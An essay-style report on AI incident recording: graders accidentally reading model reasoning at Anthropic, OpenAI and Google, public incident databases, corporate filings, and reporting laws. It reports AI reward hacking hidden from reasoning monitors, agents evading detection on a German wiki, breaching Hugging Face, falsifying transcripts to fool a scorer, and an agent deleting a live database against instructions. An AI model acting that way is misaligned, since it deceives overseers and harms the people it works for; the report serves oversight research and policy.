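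In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including staff from all three companies, published a position paper arguing that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning was valuable but fragile. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. Such tests can reveal damage after training, but they do not show whether a grader was reading the reasoning.

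### Two leaks in one Claude model

Anthropic's first recorded case involved Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt, attributes that case to unclear priorities about whether to avoid the practice at all. The next case was a technical error in training Opus 4.6, which Anthropic reported in that model's system card in February 2026. The error exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, concentrated near the end of training.

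Anthropic disclosed the largest error on 7 April 2026, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical fault had let the grading code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved using a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. The fault had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

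The larger leak had already affected Opus 4.6 when Anthropic described the small one in that model, and it went on to affect Mythos Preview. Anthropic had therefore not fixed a mistake and then repeated it. The 737's rudder valve likewise had a second fault that the repair ordered after the Chicago incident did not address.

Anthropic does not know how much the 8% error changed Mythos Preview. In one test, a model has to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected such abilities, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise by itself.

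Some readers doubted that the error mattered. In comments on another copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one argued that graders in these areas check only whether the model has finished the task, so its reasoning wouldn't affect the grade. Others replied that a grader might still penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports this reply, because in some cases the graders that saw the reasoning were preference models, which judge the quality of an answer instead of checking it against a fixed result.

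The commenters also reported that the problem affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. One quoted Anthropic as saying that the reduction did not significantly change success at secret tasks. That is mildly reassuring, but the two models probably differed in other ways too.

### OpenAI's scan of past training

In spring 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it, too, had given some of its graders access to models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect such access automatically and applied it to earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

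Mallen and Greenblatt had previously praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. They had noticed that its models wrote quite openly about their intent to misbehave, and had heard that staff were working hard to protect the reasoning. Both may have been true, but neither could show that every grader was set up correctly.

OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft of its report and added answers to the reviewer's main questions before publishing it. The company thought the damage was small because graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and because the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no difference in its score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

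Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, estimating that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised. The remaining concern was a possible rare effect that averages would miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the attempts the affected grader saw, and the grader had marked down only those. That would be 0.0015% of all attempts, or about one in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The average scores would barely move, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

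Whether so little pressure could matter depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer guessed that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, and 0.0015% of that would be 150 million. The reviewer also warned that the published evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of choosing only favourable results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), in a section updated on 24 April, shows the model doing somewhat worse overall than GPT-5 Thinking on the monitorability tests, with large declines in two groups of tests. After reading examples, staff concluded that much of the decline probably came from faults in the tests, and they plan to leave out the two sets responsible until they have better versions. This is sensible if the tests are faulty, but the model got worse on these same tests, so someone will have to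 remember to bring them back.

### What happened in Google's small run

Google provided the clearest evidence of harm, although it came from a run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well as its work.

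Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The use of certain words fell by 61%, but open hacks did not necessarily fall by as much. If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly described ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A monitor that searched for hacking words would have shown a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

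In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The result may not fully apply to the other companies' models. Google's grader penalised the behaviour that the model's reasoning might reveal, whereas many of Anthropic's affected tasks may have given a grader little reason to react to the reasoning.

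### The order of the errors

The companies disclosed these errors in a different order than they made them. A model is trained before it is released, so each model's release date is the latest its error could have occurred.

| Error | It happened before | First disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: unclear priorities | May 2025 | Later, in a pilot risk report |
| Claude Opus 4.6: small leak | February 2026 | February 2026 |
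| Claude Opus 4.6, then Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview: large leak | February 2026 for the first model | 7 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking: affected grader | 5 March 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Google's small run | October 2026 | October 2026 |

OpenAI could not have used Anthropic's April disclosure to prevent its own error, because GPT-5.4 Thinking was already on sale. Even the report on the small leak in February probably came too late. The April disclosure may have prompted OpenAI to look for the same fault, although the company may already have been building its detector.

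A stronger sign that a company had ignored the lesson would be a training run that began after the April disclosure, contained the same fault and had no check for it. Showing this would require records of when the run started, when engineers last changed its grading code, and whether anyone responsible for that code had seen the warning. Opus 4.7 is the closest known case, if the commenters' figure is right. But Anthropic seems to have been testing that model in April, so most of its training may have been over before anyone found the fault. Similarly, OpenAI was already training GPT-5.5 when its staff found the cause of the goblins.

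If Google's run took place after the spring, the company had two recent examples to learn from and still made the mistake. If it took place much earlier, Google may have had the most useful measurements of the three companies while the others were still making the error. In that case, the delay in sharing them would deserve more attention than the mistake itself.

Missing the older warnings is harder to excuse. OpenAI wrote the March 2025 paper and still let a grader read the reasoning of a model it released a year later. Its safety researchers had not forgotten the danger, since they published tests for it in December 2025, but the company apparently had not applied that knowledge to all of its grading code. Mallen and Greenblatt suspect something similar happened at Anthropic. They imagine that many teams built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that all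 of them kept the reasoning away from the grader. They call this wild speculation, but it fits Broekema's view that lessons have to pass between units.

### A warning compared with a check

A warning works only if the engineer who writes the next grader has read it and remembers it at the right moment, while an automatic check can work even when nobody is thinking about the problem. Redwood Research describes a simple check, which is to change only the reasoning in an attempt the model has already made and score it again. If the score changes more than it normally does when the same attempt is graded twice, the grader is probably reading the reasoning.

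Mallen and Greenblatt estimate that one person could build a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks. They also think a few hours' work could have exposed the 8% error when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because anyone who inspected what the grader received in 100 random samples would probably have noticed it. At a rate of 8%, 100 samples have a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected case. For the earlier leak, which had a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is only 1%. Raising it to 95% would require about 30,000 samples, so only software could reliably find an error that rare.

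The manual inspection also depends on the inspector knowing that graders are not supposed to see the reasoning. An inspector who hasn't been told this could take the reasoning for useful extra information. One commenter said that software teams routinely run automatic tests before deploying new code, and guessed that the engineers and the safety staff had not been talking to each other.

OpenAI's detector worked on old runs as well as new ones, so the company could find errors that occurred before it started looking for them. This requires a record of what each grader received, which a company may not think to keep when it saves a model's weights and transcripts. Another company can use a published warning straight away, while a detector built around one company's training software may not run anywhere else. The simplest way to combine the two would be to publish the test method with the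 warning, as Mallen and Greenblatt did, and let each company build its own version.

Even a perfect check of this kind would cover only direct access. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure on its models' reasoning, but pressure on what a model tells users can also change what it writes in its reasoning. Greenblatt thinks this effect did more than the accidental errors to make Claude's reasoning less open. Models can also inherit habits from older models, because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in this chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic no longer trains models that way on purpose, but its new models may still learn the habit.

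## Public databases of AI incidents: what they keep and what they lose

An engineer at one AI company cannot search another company's transcripts or inspect its grading code. Public incident databases are a partial substitute. They collect reports of AI failures, and a company cannot delete the entries about its own incidents. But they can include only what someone has already made public, and they need people and money to keep running.

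### How the AI Incident Database works

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", according to McGregor's talk at a US government workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), states the project's purpose in its title. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards et al., 2025) reports that aviation, where incident reporting had helped make flying safer, inspired the project, and that its intended users were product managers, risk officers and engineers.

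Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article but can be a legal complaint or a company's statement. An editor checks whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, then adds it to the incident's existing entry or, if there is none, opens a new numbered entry. The founding paper gives several reasons for keeping more than one report in an entry, including that people often disagree about how to describe an incident and that more varied wording makes it easier to find in a search. Because alleged harms qualify, an entry does not prove that the AI system was at fault.

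The AIID has roughly doubled in two years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) gives totals of 6,173 reports by May 2026 and 1,597 incidents by 27 July, or about four reports per incident.

New submissions wait in a queue until someone reviews them. McGregor does not give the queue's length in the talk, but the closing credits list only Daniel Atherton as the editing team. If that is the whole team, the AIID could lose much of its working knowledge when one person resigns. The editors have published their guidelines, which would help a successor, but they cannot cover every judgement about whether two articles describe the same event.

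Funding is another weak point. In a January post, *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), McGregor reports that hosting costs jumped in December 2025 because traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. In November, users downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the database. McGregor doubts that philanthropic funding suits maintenance and would rather have sponsorship from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AIID, was starting a one-year trial with a few of these companies. Sponsors get early access to the data and a say in how the database develops.

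These companies need the data, so they have a reason to keep paying. But they also sell protection against the incidents the AIID describes, so how they use their influence is worth watching. One year is a short commitment for a record meant to outlast the staff and products it covers.

### Four other collections

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to group related news articles into entries and summarize them. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025. People select the entries in the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, which covers disputes as well as harms.

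| Collection | How entries get in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone submits a report; editors review it | Depends on editors' time |
| OECD monitor | Software groups news articles | Errors in automatic summaries |
| AIAAIC | People select incidents and controversies | Many dates give only the month or year |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Takes incidents from the AIID and relabels them | Inherits the AIID's gaps |
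| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers search 17 kinds of source | Covers only AI agents and similar systems |

The OECD's automated monitor records far more incidents than the other databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD records and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two thirds of these (6,129) were only in the OECD monitor.

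Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) accept a record into *The Agent Incident Registry* only if they can retrieve a source and quote the words that support it. If a source doesn't settle a question, they mark the answer as unknown. They also separate harm that happened from weaknesses that researchers only demonstrated. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the check was not independent. The registry draws heavily on a few sources. One security website supplied 75 of the 336 records in its main group, which covers generative AI systems that took an action themselves.

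### Lost links and unfinished labels

Entries depend on their sources, and web pages disappear. Nobody seems to have published a count of dead links in the AIID. The nearest figure comes from Kumar and colleagues, who set aside 52 leads, about one for every nine records they accepted, because they could not retrieve anything to support them. Some of these leads may never have had a good source. The researchers also gave 30 of the accepted records only medium confidence, a grade they allowed when the original source was unavailable.

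Keeping several reports for each incident protects against dead links. If one link in five goes dead, an incident with a single report has a 20% chance of losing its only source, while an incident with four has about a 0.2% chance of losing them all (0.2⁴). The real advantage is smaller, because all four articles may repeat the same vanished post. Anyone can also download the whole AIID, so copies should survive even if the organisation shuts down.

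Incident labels are less complete. In 2024 the AI Incident Database had two main sets of labels. One, devised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes harm, and the other covers a system's goals, its methods and the causes of its failure. Paeth and colleagues report that editors and researchers had applied the harm labels to 214 incidents and the failure labels to 188, each less than 30% of the database.

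The harm labels do not seem to have kept up with the database since. Chincholikar and Chawla looked up the severity of 307 incidents and found a CSET classification for only 40, or 13%. The original 214 labels would cover the same share of the database in July 2026 if nobody had added any after 2024. The match is only suggestive, because the 307 incidents all involved large American companies. CSET had also intended the labels to show what was possible, not to cover every incident.

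Missing labels have become easier to fill in. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude to classify all 9,001 incidents, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100. A model can therefore add many of the missing labels cheaply, but it can't supply a cause that none of the articles mention.

### Duplicates and wrong dates

Kumar and colleagues found that 115 of their 602 candidate records (19%) were duplicates. If duplicates stay in a database, a much-discussed incident will look like several. Paeth and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which editors can end up with one entry for several accidents. This can happen when news reports of crashes involving the same car model lack the technical details to tell them apart. For unexplained incidents, this second mistake is probably worse. The NTSB solved the crash of Flight 585 by comparing it with two similar events,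 and merging all three into one entry would have hidden the pattern.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for finding existing incidents that resemble a new report, to give an editor a short list to check. This suits the AIID well because the editor still makes the decision.

The date when the harm began is often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues could find it for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents (48%). Where they also had the date under which a database listed the incident, the listed date was later by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days in a quarter of cases. Some of this delay is unavoidable, since a biased algorithm may run for years before anyone notices.

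The error can still change a study's result. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before it occurred. When they used the databases' listed dates instead of the start dates, another 106 incidents appeared to follow a warning. The companies had published those warnings after the harm began but before the listed date.

An entire incident database project can also stop. Several efforts to document AI incidents have appeared since 2018, and Richards and colleagues single out two, the AIID and AIAAIC, as both prominent and actively maintained. A database that nobody updates is still useful for older incidents, but readers may mistake its lack of recent entries for a lack of recent incidents.

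### Four records of one German wiki

The message board that OpenAI's agents set up on DseWiki shows how much these records can differ. Willison dates the agents' first posts there to 24 May 2026. The OECD monitor has at least three entries on the episode. One is *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*. Another has a similar title but gives a different year. The third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, combines the wiki episode with the attack on Hugging Face. The AIID has one entry, *Incident 1668*, with three reports attached.

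| Record | Start date | Scale | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, *Hijack German Programming Wiki* | May 2023 | Over 15,000 edits | General public |
| OECD, *Hijack German Wiki* | Spring 2024 | Over 15,000 edits | General public |
| OECD, *Unauthorized Takeover* | None in the summary | More than 18,000 messages | Business |
| AIID, incident 1668 | 24 May 2026 | Thousands of edits | DseWiki and website operators |

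The wrong years probably came from the software that writes the OECD's summaries. A news article from September 2026 that mentions "May" or "this spring" doesn't state the year, and a language model may have filled in the wrong one. Anyone who uses these entries to plot the history of AI agents could conclude that thousands of agents were secretly cooperating in 2023. A search limited to 2026 events could miss two of the three entries.

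Another entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), describes agents that broke into companies including Hugging Face, then adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. Those statements cannot both be true of the same agents. The summary seems to have mixed up the breach with other, smaller cases that OpenAI was reviewing at the time.

The AIID's editors got the date right, kept everything in one place, and recorded OpenAI's objection to the word "hacking". But on its page about the wiki, the AIID still describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI", although the company confirmed on 5 September that they were its own. Even a careful entry can go out of date within days if nobody updates it. One of the OECD's entries gives the wrong year, but it records that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it,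 which the AIID's summary leaves out.

None of the four summaries includes why the agents chose that wiki or who at OpenAI first noticed them. The reason for the choice may not be known yet, but somebody at OpenAI could presumably say who first noticed the agents.

### Why the cause is usually missing

Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to a database editor from facts that are unattainable. A fact is unavailable if, for example, a company knows which version of a model was running but has not said. It is unattainable if, for example, nobody logged the model's outputs or somebody destroyed the logs. This is close to the difference between an incident with no public explanation and one with no explanation at all. More openness would help only with the unavailable facts, so Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

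The AIID has a good way to record an open question. Its failure labels mark a suggested cause as known or potential, and include the supporting text and the annotator's reasoning. A later editor with better evidence can upgrade or withdraw the label. The NTSB's first verdict on Flight 585 similarly left the question open, naming two possible causes and choosing neither. However, the AIID's failure labels covered only 188 incidents in 2024.

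A label can also make an unexplained incident look explained. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, with "distributional bias" recorded as the cause. The chatbot appears to be Microsoft's Tay, from 2016. In a talk ten years later, McGregor used Tay as an example of a security incident, in which the AI system is the target. An engineer who trusted the first label would look for a fault in the training data, while one who trusted McGregor's would look at what users had done to the chatbot. Both labels may be partly right, but neither gives the root cause.

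The records seldom give causes because they draw on news reports. A reporter can interview the person an AI system harmed, and can usually get a short statement from the company, but finding out why the system failed would take access to its code and logs. Even the company's own staff may need weeks to interpret those, and by then the story is no longer news. McGregor also attributes companies' silence to legal risk, since the same data can improve a product and support a lawsuit over it.

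### Harms that never make the news

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD, and found no account by a child. Every record came through someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, were probably undercounted because no single event gave anyone a reason to report them.

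*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but individual failures get less news coverage as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper.

If so, the public record has its own form of normalisation. After NASA's engineers stopped worrying about burnt seals, they could still find records of them in their files. But when journalists stop treating a kind of failure as news, it never enters a database that depends on press reports. Suppose there are 1,000 such failures one year and the press covers one in ten, then 2,000 the next year and the press covers one in twenty. The database gains 100 entries each year, so it doesn't show that the number of failures has doubled.

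Researchers can avoid some of this by looking outside the databases. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for posts in which people had shared conversations with AI systems or screenshots of agents at work. It looked for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. The study analysed more than 183,420 transcripts, scored possible cases on a nine-point scale, and found 698 distinct incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that scored at least five.

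For comparison, the AIID had collected 1,597 incidents of every kind in the eight years to July 2026. The two collections used different thresholds, and many of the cases from X were probably too minor or too technical for a newspaper to cover. But these are the near misses that safety researchers most want to keep on record, because behavior that does limited damage now, such as a coding agent getting around a restriction and deleting someone's files, could do a great deal in a more powerful system.

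The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject does not seem to explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain it, but the study did not measure how many more people were running them by March. The evidence also varies in reliability, because a link to a shared chatbot conversation is hard to fake but a screenshot is easy to edit or crop.

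Transcripts that users share online have an advantage over news articles because they preserve what the model actually wrote. But they are easily lost, since a user can delete a post and a company can change or withdraw its sharing feature. A researcher who wants the evidence to last has to store a copy, which means keeping other people's conversations.

### Incidents that companies leave out of their filings

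A company could keep its own public record, and companies listed in the United States already have to file reports for investors. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether AI incidents appear in these filings. They matched 307 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 with 21 American companies. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of the incidents. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

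| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read the full filings for 40 of the incidents in the bottom two rows and found none. They also tried longer and shorter periods, with almost the same result. The disclosed incidents tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless car unit, Cruise. Severity made no detectable difference to whether an incident was disclosed, but with only seven disclosures, the researchers could have missed a real effect.

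This does not show that the companies broke the law. They have to report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and few AI incidents matter to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which by Allmendinger and colleagues' count has more recorded incidents than any company with US filings except Alphabet.

Companies rarely revise their general warnings as they learn from incidents, though doing so could make the warnings useful. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings before and after each one, and found that only 23 (about 1%) led to a change that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm. They also found 972 occasions on which a company began to warn about a new type of AI risk, only 6% of them within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most followed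 the release of ChatGPT, when companies added such warnings at about the same time.

One of their examples is the message in which Google's Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet's annual report from January 2024 had already warned that the company's AI might produce harmful content. The next annual report, published about three months after the incident, added violations of publicity rights to the list of AI risks but left the warning about harmful content unchanged. An investor who read both reports would not have learned of the incident.

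Google's filings contain almost no public record of incidents. For most of these 307 incidents, outside databases probably preserve far more than the company has told its investors. Lawyers write the warnings in these filings cautiously, though, and Google's engineers may have learned a great deal that the filings do not mention.

### What a database can do without causes

Defenders of the databases argue that an entry can be useful without explaining the failure. Richards and colleagues use the AIID to study who takes responsibility after an AI system causes harm. News articles are a reasonable source for that question, because reporters usually ask who built the system and how the company responded. People can thus use an entry to hold a company to its promise to fix something, even if nobody outside the company knows what was broken.

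Some evidence suggests that publicity changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit that published the error rates of several commercial AI systems, after which the companies narrowed the gaps between groups of people. In both cases somebody had measured the problem, so readers could compare companies or check for improvement, which they can't do with a typical incident report.

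Databases can also reveal trends if researchers are careful about what they count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising number of reports may reflect more reporting, wider use of AI, or a higher rate of harm. Their method estimates harm and use separately and compares their growth rates. If harm is growing faster than use, the technology is becoming more dangerous for each person exposed to it. McGregor, who founded the AIID, is a co-author, so the paper is partly a defence of that database, but the method does not depend on that.

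One of their examples concerns chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. When the researchers estimated how many cases each entry represented, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of the 2025 entries described a single person or a safety test, but three covered much larger groups, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. Counting entries would have missed nearly all of this harm, but the estimated total depends on just a few entries. The researchers treat such totals as a minimum and look for better sources.

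They also argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias affects every year equally. That holds if the bias is constant, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a reason to think it isn't. If the press loses interest in ordinary AI failures, a falling count could mean that AI has become safer or that people have become used to its failures. For autonomous vehicles, evidence such as crash filings and miles driven can settle the question, but the public has no equivalent for most chatbots and agents.

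The Agent Incident Registry is more directly useful to engineers. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every test case involved an attacker, and together they covered only three of the twelve kinds of system in which the registry's incidents had occurred. The registry also had 92 failures in which nobody had attacked the agent. In one, according to news reports, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for this kind of failure, but its engineers could add a test after reading the record, even without knowing why the agent deleted the database.

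### Whether a database has prevented a repeat

None of these studies shows that consulting an incident database prevented a repeat incident, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does. The AIID had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, according to McGregor, and central banks and intergovernmental organisations rely on its data. This is good evidence of demand. NASA's lessons-learned database had a more obvious audience in the agency's own managers, but they seldom opened it.

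The closest thing to a test is a classroom study, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari's *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023). Students read summaries of ten incidents and chose the one that caught their attention. They then answered questions about its source, who was responsible, who might have been harmed and how people had dealt with it, but they did not have to say why the system had failed. The study concerns awareness of AI harms, which may well make someone a more careful engineer, but it did not follow the students into their jobs.

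Prevention is hard to measure because an incident that never happens leaves no record. A company could make it easier by requiring its engineers to search an incident database before each release and note any tests they added as a result. Researchers could then check how often those tests caught a fault. They could also compare later incidents between teams that searched and similar teams that did not, but serious incidents are so rare that the comparison would need many teams or several years.

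## Reporting laws: which incidents must be recorded and investigated

Public databases contain only what somebody has chosen to publish. A law could require a company to report incidents it would not otherwise disclose, to keep the evidence and to look for the cause. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found reporting duties for general-purpose AI only in China, the European Union, California and South Korea as of November 2025. New York and Illinois have since added reporting duties, according to AEI's comparison of the American laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

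To preserve the record of an unexplained incident, a law would have to apply before anyone knew the cause, and ideally before anyone was badly hurt. It would also have to protect the evidence until someone could explain the incident. Neither the EU's law nor California's does all of this.

### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, one after unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other after a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth, the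 only one that requires no harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

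The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could include incidents that injure nobody, such as a model copying people's private data.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
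|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Not covered | Only some cases of deception |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Cause | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Not required |
| Records to keep | Include technical documentation of the model | Material cut from published safety documents, for five years |
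| Who can read a report | EU or national authorities | State officials, who may pass it to other authorities |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required, but the state must review each report |

A company reporting an incident to California has to give its date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can leave out the cause. If it finds the cause later, it may amend the report but does not have to.

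The EU's approach suits unexplained incidents better. The European Commission's reporting template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", but leaves the definitive answer to a final report, so the file stays open while the company investigates. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes the third draft, under which signatories would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse the root cause. The paper points out that the EU had not yet described how to carry out this analysis or what information to base it on. Without that guidance, a company could delete the logs it needs to reconstruct the events.

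California's five-year rule does little to prevent this. It requires companies to keep the passages they remove from their published safety documents, for example to guard trade secrets. The section on incident reports has no similar rule for transcripts or model weights.

SB 53 gives companies another way to record strange behaviour. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk of a model getting round oversight. A conscientious company could describe an unexplained anomaly in one of these summaries, but only if its staff had already linked it to a possible catastrophe.

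### How the laws handled the breach at Hugging Face

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

This is probably the natural reading of the law, although the deception clause leaves some room for argument. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. But in the cases outside reviewers saw, the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. The state would also have had to conclude that their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law gives no method for measuring that.

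A company normally applies this vague test to itself, and has an interest in reading it narrowly. According to Wei and Heim, when some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the German wiki or the incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that no incident has qualified or that companies have not reported those that did. Because the reports are confidential,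 the public cannot check which is true.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so the claim can't be tested. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have helped more than a broader reporting duty because an auditor can look for incidents that a company has overlooked.

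The EU's authorities know more. OpenAI notified them of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The European Commission has also confirmed that it received a report on the wiki. These files should remain available even if OpenAI reorganises. But GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share their lessons across the industry. The public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into, independent researchers and government evaluators.

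California may soon change its rules. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 18 November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and independent safety checks both during training and after release (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

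### What a harm threshold leaves out

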